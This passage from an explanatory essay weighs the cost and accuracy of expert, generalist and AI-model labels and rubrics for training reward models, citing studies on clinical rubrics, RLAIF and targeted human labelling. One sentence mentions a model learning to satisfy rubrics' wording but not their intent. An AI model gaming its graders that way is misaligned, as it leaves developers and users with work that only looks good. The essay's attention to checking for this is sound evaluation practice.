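| Format | Work for the new model | Expert minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, short patient answer | read drafts and change the poor ones | 0.5 per draft, 2 per changed draft |
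| Comparison, two legal answers | judge a new pair | 1.9 |
| Rubric, one clinical case | read new outputs and write or revise criteria | 18 |

The last figure is the median clinicians reported in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which evaluated software that writes consultation notes. Each clinician read three to five notes from different versions of the software, chose the best and worst, and wrote criteria for what the software should produce. A second clinician then repeated this independently, so a reviewed rubric would take about twice as long. The work was hardest when the best and worst notes differed only slightly, which will happen more often as models improve.

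If a quarter of the lawyer's 340 rubrics no longer distinguish between a new model's answers, revising those 85 would take about 26 hours, enough time to make about 800 new comparisons. But it is easier to find out what needs work with rubrics. A model grader can score 16 new answers to every question overnight and list the rubrics that all 16 satisfy, whereas a developer can't tell whether an old reward model still agrees with the lawyer until the lawyer has judged some new pairs. The overnight check won't catch a model that has learned to satisfy the rubrics' wording but not their intent, so the lawyer also has to read some of the highest-scoring reviews without looking at the rubric.

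## When generalists or AI systems can replace the expert

A developer with 100 hours of a lawyer's time would like someone cheaper to do part of the work. Suppose the lawyer picks the better of two contract reviews 90% of the time and earns $100 an hour. A careful graduate with no legal training is right 75% of the time and earns $15. At 1.92 minutes per comparison, the lawyer's verdict costs $3.20 and the graduate's $0.48. If an odd number $n$ of such generalists judge the same pair, each with accuracy $p$, and err independently, the majority is right with probability

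$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Generalists | Cost | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.48 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | $1.44 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | $2.40 | 90% | 84% |
| 7 | $3.36 | 93% | 85% |

If their errors are independent, five generalists voting together match the lawyer's accuracy for three-quarters of the price. The last column assumes that people without legal training all take "shall indemnify" to mean full protection and therefore get the same 15% of the pairs wrong. Each is right on 88% of the other pairs, and so is still right on 75% overall. But no number of votes can raise the majority's accuracy above 85%, and if the misconception caused all their errors, voting would not improve accuracy.

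Shared errors also inflate agreement between two generalists, here from 63% of pairs to 82%, so the developer might not notice the problem. A reward model trained on the generalists' labels would then learn the misconception.

Voting can also fail when judges differ in ability. For *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) trained small models on crowd workers' labels of Wikipedia comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. They chose the 150 most accurate workers and the 150 least accurate. A model trained on majority votes got 66.6% of test comments right, while one trained on every individual label got 70.8%. Their method, which estimates each worker's reliability during training and gives unreliable workers less weight, reached 73.1%.

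This kind of weighting needs no expert, but it estimates workers' reliability from the labels alone. If most workers share a misconception, it would probably rate them as the reliable ones. Its reliability estimates were also weakest when there were only two possible labels, as in a comparison.

### Specialists, students and crowd workers

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how people and language models labelled political texts. The study took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and asked a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it concerned fiscal policy. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled every text, as did 13 language models, and 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each. An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce.

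In the seven studies with clearer questions, the students' agreement with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with the students at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the students' agreement with one another fell to 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. In both groups of studies, crowd workers agreed with the students less than recent models did.

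Subject specialists also labelled some texts from two of the studies. Nakamura and colleagues found no systematic sign that the students disagreed with the specialists more than with one another. Students with general training in the field could apparently replace specialists here, while recent models were a better replacement than crowd workers. The result may not hold for contracts, because the instructions in these studies defined each category and the judges needed little other knowledge. The students also had no practice round, and a trained team would probably have agreed more.

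Better instructions helped more than a change of judge. In one study, rewriting the definitions and adding rules for mixed cases raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

Generalists can do some medical labelling for the same reason. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), graduates from an annotation company could label two medical datasets without medical training because the guidelines spelled out which patterns in the text to look for. At least four annotators chose the same label for 80.1% of the items in one dataset and 61.1% in the other. These figures measure consistency, and the misconception example shows that consistent labels can still be wrong.

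The lawyer could similarly write two pages on how to recognize a weak indemnity, with examples of misleading clauses. If that raised each generalist's accuracy from 75% to 85%, a majority vote of three would be right 94% of the time, provided their remaining errors were independent.

### 919 clinician hours and $14 of computing

A rubric also turns expertise into instructions, and a model can write one for almost nothing. Shah and colleagues, whose clinicians averaged 17.7 minutes per rubric, tested whether a model's rubrics agree with the clinicians'. They used 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations, and Canvas Medical's consultation-note software, Hyperscribe.

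Twenty clinicians worked 919 hours over five months. For each case, two of them separately marked the best and worst of several notes and wrote a rubric. A model then used that rubric to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

The clinicians produced 3,108 accepted rubrics, which cost about $29.50 each if they earned $100 an hour. (The study's dataset table counts 3,060.) That average includes time spent on rejected rubrics, since the table lists 5,797 created. The researchers used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, two per case, so each one they used took about 33 minutes and cost $56.

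OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric per case from the transcript and the patient's record, for about $14 in total, or $0.02 per rubric. These rubrics did not have to pass the test required of the clinicians' rubrics. Applying it would have taken little extra work, because the clinicians had already marked the best and worst notes.

To compare the rubrics, Shah and colleagues used each one to rank the ten notes that a version of the software wrote for a case. Ten notes make 45 pairs. If two rubrics put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders, and there are no ties, their agreement is

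$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{45}$$

This is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 like the rank correlation in *JudgmentBench*. A value of 0.55 means the rubrics agree on about 35 of the 45 pairs, and 0.39 means about 31. The table gives the median over all cases.

| Version of the software | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
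| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

From version 5 onwards, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. But about two-thirds of the change in the gap between these two levels of agreement came from clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Most notes from version 5 onwards scored near the maximum, so small differences decided the ranking and even good rubrics would agree less.

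The researchers attribute the rest to the model's rubrics improving. That seems unlikely, because o3 apparently wrote only one set of 823 rubrics, which the researchers applied to every version. A change in the notes is a more plausible cause. For example, the newer notes may have differed more on points that both kinds of rubric reward.

Two rubrics can also agree on rankings without being interchangeable. Suppose one rewards recording a drug's dose and the other rewards recording why the doctor prescribed it. Because careful notes contain both details and careless notes contain neither, the two rubrics rank them the same way. But a model trained only on the second rubric isn't rewarded for recording doses and may stop doing so. If it does, the two rubrics' rankings would diverge. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction, and claim agreement on ranking but not clinical equivalence.

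Some of the agreement also came from the study's design. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and another on not repeating the patient's existing record, and the clinicians' rubrics had a median of only five criteria. The task also suited a model, because the rubrics checked whether a note matched the conversation, not whether the treatment was right. Four of the researchers worked for Canvas Medical, which also funded the clinicians' work.

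For the lawyer, a model-written rubric is most promising when the contract contains the answer to a question, such as whether a cap applies. The study provides little evidence about criteria that depend on what a court would decide or a client would accept.

### Preference labels from a model

Models have been replacing human judges in comparisons for several years. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on human preferences and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, then used each for reinforcement learning. They had PaLM 2 judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affected its choices.

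People preferred summaries from the model trained with AI labels to those from the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, neither training method had a significant advantage. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of answers from the model trained with AI labels were rated harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human labels.

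Lee and colleagues put the cost at about $0.06 per AI label and $0.67 per human label. At $3.20, the lawyer's label would cost about 50 times as much as the model's. However, summarizing Reddit posts and holding a polite conversation need no professional knowledge, so the experiment shows only that a model can replace ordinary annotators. Combining human and AI labels was no better than using human labels alone, though the researchers tried only a few methods.

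Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first but expects larger projects to add human data later. Cheaper labels have not completely replaced human data.

Evidence from professional work is more mixed. GPT-4.1 applied HealthBench's broad criteria about as consistently as physicians did, but the automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. An average can also hide a serious weakness in one category. For *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two graduate students of clinical medicine sorted 500 of a model's medical answers into three types. They agreed with an automated system's labels 94%, 82% and 71% of the time, depending on the type. When Claude Opus 4.6 labelled answers as a further check, agreement was 88.1% for one type and 44.1% for another that is easily confused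 with it.

Comparing a model with the average of several experts can also make the model look better than any one expert. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how well answers gave emotional support. On one quality, the experts' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.40, while two models' agreement with the experts' average was 0.63 and 0.65. Averaging cancels some of each expert's individual variation, so the paper warns against concluding that the models outperformed the experts.

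### Sending people only the hard pairs

If a model can label most pairs well, the developer can save the lawyer for the rest. The difficulty is finding those pairs without already knowing the right labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in repeated rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these labels, then scores both answers in each pair.
3. The program keeps labels that the reward model strongly supports. Where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o, the program reverses the label.
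4. People label pairs from the doubtful region next to the reversed ones. The program repeats these human labels in the training data so that they count for more, and a new reward model learns from the corrected set.

The method relies on the reward model learning the main pattern from easy pairs, so that GPT-4o's mistakes stand out as exceptions. On a set of dialogues, people labelled 6% of the pairs, and the reward model's agreement with human preferences on test data reached 89.6%, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%. On Reddit summaries, people labelled 7%, and agreement reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. Five rounds without any human labels brought almost no improvement.

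The researchers then ran DPO with each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each resulting model's answers to the SFT model's.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

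Targeted labels did slightly better than a full set of human labels, perhaps because the method filters out some human errors. If labeling the same share of pairs worked for contracts, the lawyer's 3,100 comparisons could be enough for a set of about 50,000 pairs. But the tasks tested needed no professional knowledge, and difficult contract pairs would take longer than the median 1.92 minutes.

Some pairs are also hard for everyone. In the study of political texts, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time when the three students were unanimous, and about a quarter of the time when the students were split. Disagreement between models is therefore a cheap way to find difficult pairs, but it doesn't show why they are difficult. The lawyer's label is valuable if the models lack a legal fact, but if the instructions are vague, the lawyer should clarify them first, since another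 label would only add an opinion. Having two lawyers judge 20 of the pairs on which the models disagree would give a rough idea of which problem is more common.

### Tools that improve the expert's labels

AI can also help experts without replacing them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested both helping and replacing experts while building a collection of 26 million comparisons, mostly by automatic means. In the first round of the project, they tried different ways of checking the labels in existing public data and measured how each changed a reward model's average benchmark score.

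The score rose by 2.3 points when people checked the labels, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models alone checked them. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved the models' checking by 0.9 points. The lawyer's old labels could therefore serve as examples for a model grader, much as physicians' rubrics helped models write new rubrics.

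A separate test kept the same annotators and changed the help they received.

| What the annotators had | Change in score from 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| The same, plus model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

Annotators could ask an AI assistant for help, but they had to make the final judgment themselves. They used a different sample of pairs for each test. Reward models trained on these samples differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked the labels, so the gain of 0.4 may not be real. The gain of 3.2 is well outside that range. The gain per hour is less clear, because looking up facts and running code takes time. A lawyer who has to confirm a court decision would probably still benefit from a search tool that finds the relevant passage.

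Help from a model can also cause anchoring, where people stay too close to the first answer they see. Shah and colleagues let clinicians start with either a blank rubric or one prefilled from the case, but they didn't report whether the two kinds of rubric ended up different. Anchoring could have made the clinicians' rubrics more like one another and perhaps more like o3's. The ophthalmologist who left in advice because it was "not completely wrong" may be an example of anchoring, but the study of edited drafts didn't measure it either.

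A developer could measure how many mistakes an expert misses by planting errors in drafts. Suppose the lawyer edits 40 model-written rubrics, and 20 of them contain a planted mistake, such as a cap that applies to the wrong losses. If the lawyer catches 14, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. To see how much anchoring on the drafts contributes to missed mistakes, a second lawyer would write rubrics for the same clauses from scratch, and a third would check both sets for errors without knowing which came from drafts.

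### What the lawyer still has to check

Models can do most of the work of applying clear criteria, labelling easy pairs and drafting rubrics when the answers are in the contract. Generalists can do this work too if their instructions include the necessary law, although the results on political texts suggest that recent models do it better than crowd workers. The lawyer still has to check a sample of the delegated work and decide what a good review must contain when that depends on unwritten practice or the client's situation.

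If a model agrees with the lawyer on a share $a$ of randomly chosen pairs, estimating $a$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

comparisons. For an agreement rate near 80%, that means 61 comparisons for a margin of ten points and 246 for five. At 1.92 minutes each, they would take about two and eight hours. But in *ProMedical* (2026), physicians took about 30 minutes to compare two answers and check them against detailed criteria. At that pace, the larger sample would take 123 hours, more than the lawyer's whole budget.

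Human annotators need more checking than a model because each person makes different mistakes. Checking 246 labels from each of 20 generalists would take the lawyer about 157 hours. That sample size is within the range estimated by Liu, Wang and colleagues, who say a checker often needs 100 to 500 labels per person. They point out that a company able to pay for so many expert checks could have the experts label the data themselves. With a model, the lawyer needs to check only one sample, however many pairs the model labels, until the developer changes the model, the instructions or the type of task.

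The model's rate of agreement with a lawyer should also be compared with the rate at which two lawyers agree. If two lawyers agree on only 75% of the pairs, a model that agrees with one of them on 75% may be as good a judge as the other. A second lawyer should therefore judge at least part of the sample, and neither lawyer should see the model's verdicts first. *Thomson* (2026) warns that inconsistent expert labels make this check unreliable, however good the model is, and recommends fixing gaps in the guidelines before using expert time on practice rounds. Experience may also matter, since the most senior lawyers in *JudgmentBench* favoured the supposedly better answers less often than junior lawyers did.

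Detecting rare but dangerous errors takes a larger sample. If the lawyer checks 300 random labels and finds no dangerous mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In a set of 50,000 labels, there could still be up to about 500 dangerous mistakes. Checking extra labels for the riskiest clauses would help, because a random sample may contain few of those clauses.

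The sample must also include labels that the models assigned with high confidence. Xu and colleagues have people check some of these, amounting to fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, or under 50 in a set of 50,000. If every model reads "shall indemnify" as full protection, they will all choose the wrong review, and a lawyer who sees only disputed pairs will never catch the mistake.
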